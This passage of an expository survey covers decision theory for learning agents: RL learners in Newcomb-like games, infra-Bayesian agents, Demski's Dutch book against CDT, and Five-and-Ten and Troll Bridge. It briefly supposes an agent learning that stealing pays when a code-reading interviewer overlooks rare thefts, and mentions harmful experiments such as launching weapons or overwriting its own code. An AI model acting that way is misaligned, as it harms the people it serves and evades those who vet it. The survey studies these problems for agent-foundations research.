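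There is some evidence of the same drift in a large language model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself made Kimi K2.6 favour CDT more, though the experimenters call this an initial demonstration. In that game, too, defecting earns more reward than cooperating, whatever fixed policy the copy follows.

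### Learners that never settle

In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death chooses his city using the same probabilities as the learner but draws independently. Survival gives a reward of 10. Choosing each city with equal probability averages 5, the best possible result, and is the only ratifiable policy. An "ε-greedy" learner cannot reach this policy because it takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and tests the other with a small probability ε. Death usually goes to the city the learner favours, until the learner's tests make the other city look better. With ε at 1%, the learner averages about 0.2 a round.

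Softmax learners do better. They take each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and a "temperature" sets how strongly they favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which averages about 6.7. The researchers set the temperature at round n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran each setting 20,000 times, or 510,000 times for α between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as a success if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds (always going there would pay 5). Softmax reliably found the mixture if it cooled slowly enough, and the success rate plotted against α had a distinct kink at 0.5.

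Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the actions. A softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They conjecture the same for a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who uses the learner's probabilities. In five simulated runs with each type of learner, the favoured action kept changing, and the ε-greedy learners' swings lasted longer and longer.

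A learner can do well in this game without converging. Always playing rock draws every round and pays 0, the best possible average. The even mixture, which is the ratifiable policy, pays (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 1%, the value used in the simulations, stays close to a single action between switches and loses only about 0.09 a round.

### Stable policies and better ones

Research on "performative prediction", where publishing a forecast changes the outcome, uses a concept similar to ratifiability. A forecasting model is performatively stable if no other model would have better predicted the data that result from its use. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a forecaster who chooses a number between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome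 produces the forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, each as wrong as possible. A constant forecast of 1/2 would halve the error. Schools can create a similar jump in outcomes when they give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of forecasts can be stable here, even though no single forecast is. If a no-regret method produces T models in turn, picking one at random is stable to within R/T however the population responds, where R is the method's total regret. Low ordinary regret leads to stability because both compare the learner's choice with alternatives while holding the environment's response fixed.

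A stable policy may not give the best result. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, where *a* pays 1/2 − cθ, *b* pays 1/2 + cθ, and θ is the probability that the learner takes *a*. Always taking *b* is stable and pays 1/2. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 raises the average to 1/2 + c/8, because sometimes taking *a* makes *b* pay more. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the policy used for comparison "does not receive its own performative effect". When the policy also changes the transitions between states, Mandal finds that even mixtures may be stable only against small changes of policy.

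The natural remedy is to score policies instead of actions. In Bell and colleagues' Newcomb's problem, a learner that one-boxes with probability x averages 5 + 5x. If it tried x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, and let the predictor respond to each, it would average 7 and 8 respectively, and so move towards one-boxing. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use such comparisons between nearby policies to estimate which direction improves the total. They prove that their algorithm approaches the best policy in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and not too strongly, that every state comes up often enough, and that what the learner maximises includes a sufficiently large bonus for randomness in the policy.

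### An infra-Bayesian learner

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, also scores policies. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every environment it considers, and its strongest guarantees hold only if the true environment is one of them. An infra-Bayesian agent may instead consider a set of environments without assigning them probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It scores each policy by its worst result across the set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

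Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing states. Their agent scores a policy π as

value(π) = min [λ · E(reward) + b], over the hypotheses it holds about π

Each hypothesis supplies an expected reward, a weight λ and an offset b. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent stores their value in b instead of discarding them as Bayesian updating does, so its later judgments agree with the plan it would have made at the start. Each round, the agent scores a finite list of policies, including randomised ones, draws an action from the best one, and updates. With a single such hypothesis and no Knightian uncertainty, it matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly in four tests with two-armed bandits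 (choices between two options with unknown chances of reward).

Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent one-boxes and has accuracy α, where 0.5 is guessing. She predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, so the agent's expected reward is

10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent correctly one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and its asymmetric version.

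These results show less about learning than the setting suggests, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn. The agent also had little to be pessimistic about, and it succeeded by letting the prediction vary with the policy. They did not run a rival learner on this problem, and an EDT agent with the same information would also one-box. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, one participant grants that the two theories agree exactly in Newcomb's problem but says they differ in other cases, such as one where an agent does best by committing to pay if it loses a coin toss. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for nearly optimal decisions by agents that face such problems repeatedly.

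Aryal and colleagues tested learning, but in an environment with no predictor. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The table compares an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always take the arm they currently rate highest. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that it is risky. Regret here is the expected shortfall against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

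| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, a second Bayesian method that explores by acting on environments drawn at random from its beliefs, did almost as badly with the wrong expectation, at 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent is therefore much safer than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk, but no better than one that is right. In mostly safe worlds, it loses an average of 0.4 each time it avoids the better arm because of a possible trap. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees allow regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent's average loss per round need not shrink with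 experience.

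## Betting with an agent about its own choice

The man in Damascus valued the survival ticket by his causal expectation while he was choosing and by his conditional expectation afterwards, so the bookmaker profited by selling it to him and then buying it back for a cent. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, used this trick to argue against any agent that has two different expectations for the same action.

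His first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses a Death who is never wrong. When the man chooses a city, he may also take a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he lives. While choosing, he gives himself an even chance of living in either city, so the bet looks worth 0.5 more than it costs. After he has chosen, but before he learns anything, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 to take on a debt of 3, due only if he lives. He is now certain he will die, so he accepts. If he lives, the payout and the debt cancel, so he loses 0.5 whatever happens. Knowing about the second offer in advance would not help him, because the bookmaker will make it and he will accept it whether or not he takes the side bet. The side bet therefore still looks 0.5 better than nothing.

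In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski asked for a general theorem and the assumptions it would need. In 2020 he gave a more rigorous argument that reversed the order of the trades.

### Two prices for the same bet

Let V(a) be the conditional expectation of action a, as before, and let C(a) be its counterfactual expectation, however the agent arrives at it. Suppose the two differ. Just before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet that is void unless the agent takes a. If C(a) is higher than V(a), the bet pays C(a) − u, where u is what the agent gets from the decision. If V(a) is higher, the bet pays u − C(a). If the amount is negative, the agent pays the bookmaker.

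The agent is not choosing yet, so it values this bet like any other, by what it expects to happen if it takes a:

value before the decision = P(a) · |C(a) − V(a)|

The bookmaker charges less than this, and the agent buys the bet. As part of the decision itself, the bookmaker then offers to buy the bet back for half the price. Every action now comes in two versions, with and without the sale, and the agent scores them all counterfactually. If it takes a, it expects u to equal C(a), so the bet is worth nothing on average. If it takes any other action, the bet is void. The agent therefore prefers to sell the bet back whichever action it takes.

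For an example with amounts, take the earlier problem with actions A and B, in which a 99% accurate predictor puts $10 on the action she does not expect. The agent has deliberated to the tie, where it gives each action a probability of one half, so C(A) is $5 and V(A) is $0.10. The bet on A pays the agent $5 if it takes A and gets nothing, and costs it $5 if it takes A and gets $10. Before the decision, the bet is worth

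0.5 × (0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 5) = $2.45

The agent buys it for $2. During the decision, the bookmaker offers $1 for it.

| Option | Expected from the decision | Expected from the bet or its sale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, keep the bet | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Take A, sell the bet | $5 | $1 | $6 |
| Take B, keep the bet | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Take B, sell the bet | $5 | $1 | $6 |

The agent sells whichever action it takes, and has lost a dollar that it could have kept by refusing to trade.

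An agent that knows about the buy-back offer can foresee the lost dollar and refuse the bet. The bookmaker can get round this, as in the Damascus version, by offering $1 to any agent that will take the other side of the bet on A, whether or not it bought the original. At the moment of decision the agent accepts, because by its counterfactual scores the other side costs nothing. Foreseeing this, it expects to lose an average of $1.45 without the original bet and exactly $1 with it. It therefore buys the original bet to protect itself from its later choice, much as the buyer of the priced boxes pays to avoid Tuesday's sale.

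The bookmaker uses only C(a), V(a) and P(a), which the agent also knows, and he makes the same profit whatever the agent does.

### What has to agree

The argument shows that an agent can avoid this loss only if its counterfactual and conditional expectations agree for every action that has a positive probability just before the choice. For a bet of the size described, the bookmaker can take almost P(a) · |C(a) − V(a)| but no more, so the possible loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a CDT agent's numbers for one-boxing are:

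| Probability of one-boxing | C(one box) | V(one box) | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $108,000 | $990,000 | $88,200 |
| 1% | $19,800 | $990,000 | $9,702 |
| One in a million | $10,001 | $990,000 | $0.98 |
| Zero | $10,000 | undefined | none |

The classical standard rules out any sure loss, but logical induction allows limited losses. Demski therefore expects the two numbers to converge over a long series of decisions if the action's probability stays above some fixed minimum. For rarer actions, the gap could stay wide for longer. He also conjectures that a far-sighted agent that knows its environment contains no traps would close those gaps too, because a large gap is a reason to try the action and see the result.

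Demski uses "CDT=EDT" for the view that the two expectations should be equal. By "CDT" he means any theory that scores actions by counterfactuals, whether it bases them on physical causes, logical connections between an agent and its copies, or something else. The bookmaker's calculation uses only the value of C(a), so it doesn't matter how the agent arrived at that value. If the agent might take one box, its counterfactual expectation for doing so has to be $990,000, and it should one-box.

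The condition also constrains theories designed to one-box. Suppose the predictor works from a rough model of the agent, and the agent knows more than she does about what it will choose. The agent then learns nothing new about the prediction from its choice, so its conditional expectations favour taking both boxes. Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, treats the prediction as depending on the choice. Demski concludes that an agent following this theory must either take both boxes here or lose money to the bookmaker, a result he calls unfortunate.

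He presents the bet as a formal version of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that picks an option expects whatever is likely given that it picks that option. It never expects to face the outcomes that a causal calculation assigns to the option, so Christiano sees no reason for them to enter the decision. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reaches a similar diagnosis using the Sleeping Beauty problem. It gives a set of bets that exploits CDT agents who, when woken, assign probability one third to the coin having landed heads. An older set exploits CDT agents who assign one half. The paper attributes this to CDT letting outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. If the predictor in the A-and-B problem were infallible, the $10 would be such an outcome, but it would still account for each action's entire $5 score.

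### An agent that knows what it will do

The last row of the Newcomb table shows the most serious limit on the argument. An agent certain to take both boxes will pay nothing for a bet that it takes one, and the two expectations for taking both boxes agree at $11,000. The agent can therefore keep valuing one-boxing at $10,000, and the bookmaker cannot profit from it.

MIRI (2021) drew attention to a critique by Alex Mennen, who asks where the positive probabilities come from if the agent follows a deterministic rule. The agent might experiment by occasionally taking each action at random. Suppose these experiments make it one-box 1% of the time, and it has bought the bet on one-boxing for $5,000. It intends to take both boxes and sell the bet. But if it can decide what to do with the bet when an experiment makes it take one box, it will keep the bet, because the opaque box is then probably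 full and the bet pays $980,200. The bookmaker no longer has a sure profit.

In Mennen's other case, the agent expects to learn something before it acts. If the bet uses the agent's present expectations, the agent may have good reason to keep the bet once those expectations have changed. If the bet uses the agent's future expectations, the agent won't buy it, because it knows that it won't take an action that looks worse at the time, so the bet will never pay.

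Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows its action, but replies that realistic agents seldom do. A logical inductor, for instance, is typically unsure which of its own expectations will turn out highest. He also grants that the agent that experiments escapes the Dutch book, but says that CDT still recommends accepting it. Philosophers intend CDT as advice for agents in general, including those that don't reliably follow it. Causal theorists rely on this when they use the smoking lesion against EDT, because it is hard to see how an agent that consistently followed either theory could be in that situation.

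This reply works best against a causalist who wants CDT to apply to every agent. A causalist can instead restrict the theory to agents that know they will follow it, but then has to give up the usual treatment of Death in Damascus, in which the man ends up undecided between the cities. In Newcomb's problem, where CDT gives a stable answer, the causalist gives up much less by restricting the theory, and Mennen's objection still stands.

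Demski also tried to extend the bet to actions of probability zero, using a rule that still assigns them a conditional expectation. The bookmaker pays the agent to accept a bet that looks bad by the agent's counterfactual scores, then charges it to cancel. If the agent were to take the action, it would rather pay the charge than leave the bet in force. But it expects to do something else, which would void the bet and let it keep the bookmaker's money.

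The setup of a problem can give an action zero probability even if the agent has no insight into its own reasoning. *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), also by Demski, describes a Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, one holding $100 and the other $1,000 or nothing. A perfect predictor puts in the $1,000 only if the agent would leave the $100 when it sees both boxes full. An agent that sees two full boxes can infer that it is about to leave the $100, so taking both has probability zero. The agent needs to know what it would get by taking both, but no bet can penalize it for being wrong. This example helped persuade Demski that agreement between the two expectations was only part of the answer.

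### Bets that disturb the decision

A bet on one's own action differs from a bet on the weather because the bettor can affect the result. Buying a bet that pays if the agent takes A might lead the agent to take A. The probability used to price the bet would then be wrong. One commenter on Demski's argument suggested that the agent should instead use its probability of taking A given that it buys the bet.

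Demski's remedy is to make the bet smaller. If it is worth a thousandth as much, it is unlikely to outweigh the difference between two actions. He notes that this fails when the actions are exactly tied, as they are in the A-and-B example. There the bet happens not to favor either action, because the agent expects the same extra dollar from selling it whichever action it takes. But a bookmaker could not count on this in every problem, so Demski has to assume that the side bets don't change the action probabilities. He also assumes that the agent's counterfactuals about the bets are reasonable, since an agent convinced that accepting any bet would bring disaster would refuse them all and never lose money.

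Demski defends these assumptions by pointing out that ordinary Dutch books also add bets to a situation without asking whether the bets change it. People bet on elections in which they can vote, for example. He also borrows an example from philosophers who discuss betting on one's own acts, in which an imp sits on the agent's shoulder and predicts what the agent will do without influencing anything. The usual betting arguments apply to the imp, and Demski asks why the agent should be different. A critic answered that the imp never has to choose, so it never gets to the step where the agent sells the bet back. Demski agreed and conceded that different laws of probability might apply to actions one can influence, though he did not know what they would be.

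### Cosmic rays

Soares and Fallenstein used the example of an agent damaged by a cosmic ray to argue that conditional expectations contain "spurious correlations", which reflect what might make the agent take an action rather than what the action would lead to. If they are right, an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should sometimes differ. A correspondent of Demski's used the example to object to the Dutch book.

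An agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, and it loses 1,000 if a cosmic ray hits it. The agent almost always goes left, and on the rare occasions when it goes right, a ray has usually scrambled its circuits. The counterfactual expectation of going right is therefore about −10, while the conditional expectation is about −1,010. The correspondent considered a bookmaker who offers the agent a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right unharmed. The bet makes going right the better choice, so a healthy agent would now go right. Going right would then no longer indicate a ray, and the gap between the two expectations, which the bookmaker meant to exploit, would disappear.

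Demski answered with smaller bets. Suppose a ray has a one in a million chance of hitting the agent, and the chance that the agent goes right as an experiment is one in a billion. Before the decision, the bookmaker offers a bet that pays 2 units if the agent is hit and goes right, at a price of one millionth of a unit. The agent values the bet at about two millionths and buys it. During the decision, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for a tenth of a millionth. The agent is about to go left, and the bet pays nothing in the counterfactual where it does, so the agent considers the bet worthless and sells it, for a certain loss of nine tenths of a millionth.

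Another commenter, using a seizure instead of the ray, proposed that the agent treat its decision as an intention and the malfunction as something that may happen afterwards. When the agent intends to go left, it knows there is still a one-in-a-million chance that a ray will send it right, so the bet is still worth about two millionths and it refuses to sell. This prevents the sale, but it does not give Demski's opponents a case in which the two expectations rationally differ. If the ray strikes only after the intention has formed, intending to go right is no evidence of a ray, and both expectations for that intention are close to −10.

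The case is harder when the ray corrupts the intention itself. If the agent could observe everything that determines its choice, including the state of its circuits, the two expectations would again agree, for the same reason that Eells's agent can smoke once it has noticed its craving. Without that self-knowledge, they still differ and Demski's bet applies. But it is hard to believe that a healthy agent should adopt the figure of −1,010 to avoid losing less than a millionth of a unit. The cosmic ray therefore remains a good reason to doubt that the two expectations must agree for very unlikely actions.

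### Whether a sure loss shows a mistake

A causalist might say that the agent has good reason to change its mind. When it considers taking A, it supposes that it will take A, which it did not know when it bought the bet. Demski replies that scoring an action is not the same as learning that one will take it, and that the agent observes nothing between the two trades. Even if the agent did learn something, it would sell the bet back whatever it learned. A rational agent may regret some bets, but it should not buy one that it is certain to want to sell at a loss.

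Other causalists deny that CDT, properly understood, leads to the loss. Schwarz argues this for Ahmed's Psycho Insurance in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a reliable predictor expected it to press, and wins it $1 if she did not. Afterwards, whether or not it pressed, the agent can bet that her prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. Pressing and then betting loses $0.50 for certain, yet an agent that starts out thinking she probably expected it to press will rate pressing above not pressing. Schwarz answers that these are only the agent's starting beliefs. If it settles on not pressing, it becomes confident that she predicted this, expects to win $0.50 on the bet, and has no reason to switch. Other states also appear stable, but this one pays best, and a version of CDT that always requires the best one never loses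 the $0.50.

This defence works because Ahmed's bet is large enough that not pressing becomes a stable choice. Demski's bets don't have this effect. In the A-and-B problem, the tie is still the only stable state after the agent buys the bet, and at the tie the agent sells.

Demski himself had doubts about how much weight a Dutch book should carry. Under both CDT and EDT, an agent sometimes wishes it could bind its later self. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he asked why he should single out the one kind of inconsistency that CDT shows and EDT does not. If all such inconsistency is a fault, the argument seems to favour UDT rather than EDT.

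By 2020 Demski had a partial answer. Suppose the agent's possible observations and actions form a branching tree, and each payoff depends only on the actions the agent actually takes. A later choice then affects only the branch on which the agent makes it. At the start, the agent values each option at that choice by the conditional expectation it will later give the option, multiplied by the probability of reaching the choice. The earlier and later selves therefore rank the options in the same way, and an EDT agent doesn't want to bind itself in advance. This covers the original Newcomb's problem, but not problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent would have done after seeing something else, such as the version with transparent boxes. A causalist can also define consistency as not wanting to change the later action while the prediction stays fixed. By that definition, CDT is consistent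 in Newcomb's problem too. Demski finds this less convincing because a CDT agent would still want to commit to one-boxing if it could do so early enough.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations in situations it actually faces, but that it should not derive its counterfactuals from its conditional probabilities. An agent that did so could reject a harmless action because it had proved that the action would end badly. Demski wants counterfactuals that come to agree with conditional expectations through experience, but he had not yet constructed a theory that provides them.

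## Five-and-Ten and Troll Bridge: false beliefs about the unchosen action that prove themselves

An agent that knows its own source code can predict itself, so it can be wrong about an action it doesn't take even without an outside predictor. It can prove that a harmless action would end badly and reject the action for that reason, which makes the proof correct. The standard examples are Five-and-Ten and Troll Bridge. Troll Bridge is also why Demski thinks an agent should not derive its counterfactuals from its conditional probabilities.

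In Five-and-Ten, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Nobody predicts its choice or moves the bills. The agent is a program that has its own source code and its environment's, and it decides by looking for proofs of what each action would pay. *Embedded Agency* describes one such program that takes the $5 because it has proved "if I take the $10, I get $0".

### Why the statement about the $10 is true

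In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. P and Q don't have to be related. If the agent takes the $5, then "I take the $10" is false, so every statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars." An agent can prove the first statement without making a logical error, but it is a mistake to use that statement to judge what taking the $10 is worth.

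People can hold odd beliefs of this sort without harm. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may only be able to imagine taking the $5 by supposing she has gone blind. That belief makes the $5 look bad, so she still takes the $10. The agent in Five-and-Ten takes the $5 because its absurd belief makes the $10 look bad.

### Löb's theorem and the proof

The agent works in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove things about the agent's program and about what PA itself can prove.

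One might expect PA to vouch for its own proofs by proving, for every statement S, "if S is provable, then S is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it does this only for statements it can already prove:

If PA proves "if S is provable, then S", then PA proves S.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which S is a contradiction. "If a contradiction is provable, then it is true" amounts to "PA is consistent", so if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

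Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if S is provable, then S", and add "S is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA doesn't prove S, and therefore that the new axiom doesn't contradict PA. This amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged system is inconsistent. The new axiom therefore contradicts PA, which means PA proves S.

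The agent in *Embedded Agency* is a program that spends a long time looking for a proof that the $5 pays more than the $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. S rates the $5 above the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
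3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true too.
5. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the two programs, so PA can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

More thinking time doesn't help, because the agent fails precisely when it searches long enough to find the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with a finite search, which applies once the limit is large enough, so the search doesn't have to be unlimited. The paper applies the theorem to a case with a better outcome, in which two copies of a program each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Both find the proof and cooperate.

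*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. It describes an agent that goes wrong because a malicious helper gives it a valid proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that it makes no difference whether an adversary supplies such a proof or the agent finds it on its own.

The program above is somewhat biased, since it acts only on proofs that favour the $5. A less biased agent would act on the first proof it found about the payoffs of both bills. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this protection can fail if the environment behaves the same way but has a more complicated program. The correct proof then gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the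 agent finds the spurious one first.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses another reason the search order matters. The argument must show that the agent will find a proof before a conflicting one, not just that the proof exists, so the agent must know something about its search order. Without such a restriction, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

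### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

The usual repair is the chicken rule, short for "playing chicken with the universe". It comes from Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the early online work on UDT. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it will not take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

An agent with sound logic never applies this rule, though the rule sounds perverse. PA cannot correctly prove that the agent will leave the $10, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking the $10. Without that proof, the agent can't go on to prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. It can still prove that each bill pays its face value, so it takes the $10.

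Benson-Tilsen shows that a well-chosen search order has the same effect. His agent goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one it can prove. If it tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $5 bill. Suppose instead that it tries the highest payoff first for both. If PA proved that the agent would leave the $10 bill, PA would also prove that if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets the highest payoff. The agent would record that payoff and take the bill, which contradicts the proof. So PA contains no such proof, and the agent records the true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best action when the designer doesn't know in advance which action pays what.

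He does not much like the result, because the agent protects itself by sabotaging its self-knowledge. He also doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. Demski is more hopeful, and in the discussion of *Musings on Exploration* he compares the rule to a commitment in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. How the agent would respond to a proof about its own action affects how well it can reason when it sees no such proof, so it might have a good reason to keep the rule.

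The protection also has gaps. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (2018), a post by Demski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant points out that the rule assumes the agent draws every consequence of what it proves. A program that proves theorems in a haphazard order might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5", the statement that would trigger the rule. It could then use the combined statement to complete the circular argument.

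The highest-payoff-first search can also fail when it is applied to other agents. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use it to define the best available action. When a program applies the procedure to itself, it gets the best result that PA can prove it could get. But suppose it examines a different program, which always picks Low from the options High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. PA can prove that this program doesn't pick Medium, so it can also prove "if it picks Medium, it gets 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best action. The program being examined has no chicken rule to prevent the spurious proof.

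### Forcing the agent to experiment

According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent's doubt about its own action is not enough to save it, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces Five-and-Ten can go through the whole circular argument within that 95%. The agent has to actually take each action now and then. Under forced exploration, it takes a random action with some small probability, so it will sometimes take the $10, get $10, and have evidence against the belief that the $10 pays nothing.

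A commenter on *Decision Theory* proposed making the probability infinitesimal, a number ε greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. An agent that had proved S would then take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε. It would average $(5 + 5ε), but S implies an average of $(5 − 5ε), so S would be false and the Löbian argument would fail.

Garrabrant replied with a case in which two agents with the same source code each face Five-and-Ten, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the $10. The agent can prove that its twin will do the same as it does, which gives an expected payoff of 5 + 5p. If it can also prove by Löb's theorem that the twin takes the $5, that gives an expected payoff of 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting formulas defaults to the $5. The twin then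 does the same, which makes the conclusion of the Löbian proof true. The commenter answered that the twin also has a tiny chance of doing something else, so the agent can prove neither that the two will match nor what the twin will do. That seems right for twins that both randomise in this way, but the agent now has to recognise which parts of its environment share its randomness.

Exploration at an ordinary rate has the two problems already described for BRIAs. One experiment can do permanent harm, and an action may turn out differently as an experiment than as a habit. *Musings on Exploration* advises against experiments such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the second problem with an agent that applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. The interviewer might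 overlook a theft that occurs only as a rare random experiment, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though an agent with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

The agent must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat experiments as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. A predictor who can foresee the experiments can also mislead the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor who rewards the agent when it explores by taking the $5 and punishes it when it explores by taking the $10.

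A logical inductor could explore at an early stage of its reasoning, when even a weak predictor could tell that it was exploring. But *An environment for studying counterfactuals* explains that by the time the inductor makes its final decision, it has worked out whether it explored, so some actions again have probability zero and it cannot score them. One participant in the discussion calls exploration a "hack" in a one-off problem. In a long series of choices, an experiment gives the agent information it can use later, but in a single choice it serves only to give the untaken action a well-defined score.

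### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and forced exploration both sometimes make an agent take an action for reasons other than its being good. In Troll Bridge, an agent can be punished for doing this. Sam Eisenstat devised the problem, and Demski described it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

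| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the bridge is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

Eisenstat's own presentation, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, uses a very simple agent. With Demski's payoffs, this agent crosses if it finds a proof that crossing pays +10, and otherwise stays where it is. It has a chicken rule built in, because a proof that it will not cross would also give it a proof that crossing pays +10, and it would cross. Yet it can prove that crossing pays −10:

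1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays +10. PA has therefore proved that crossing pays −10 and that it pays +10, which together imply that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But PA can also follow the agent's program, see that the search succeeds, and prove that the agent does cross. PA has contradicted itself.
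5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true.
7. PA can carry out steps 1 to 6, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing pays −10.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields +10, since the agent would then cross and steps 3 and 4 would give a contradiction. The agent finds no reason to cross and gets 0.

Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would have blown up, when it should at most be unsure. The agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge. He does not object to the refusal to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety it cannot prove.

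Eisenstat finds the fault in step 3, which infers from the crossing that the proof search succeeded. The search causes the crossing, so this step infers a cause from its effect. The inference is logically valid, but a causal counterfactual requires cutting the link between an action and its causes before working out what follows from the action. Eisenstat says that logic has no good equivalent of this cut yet.

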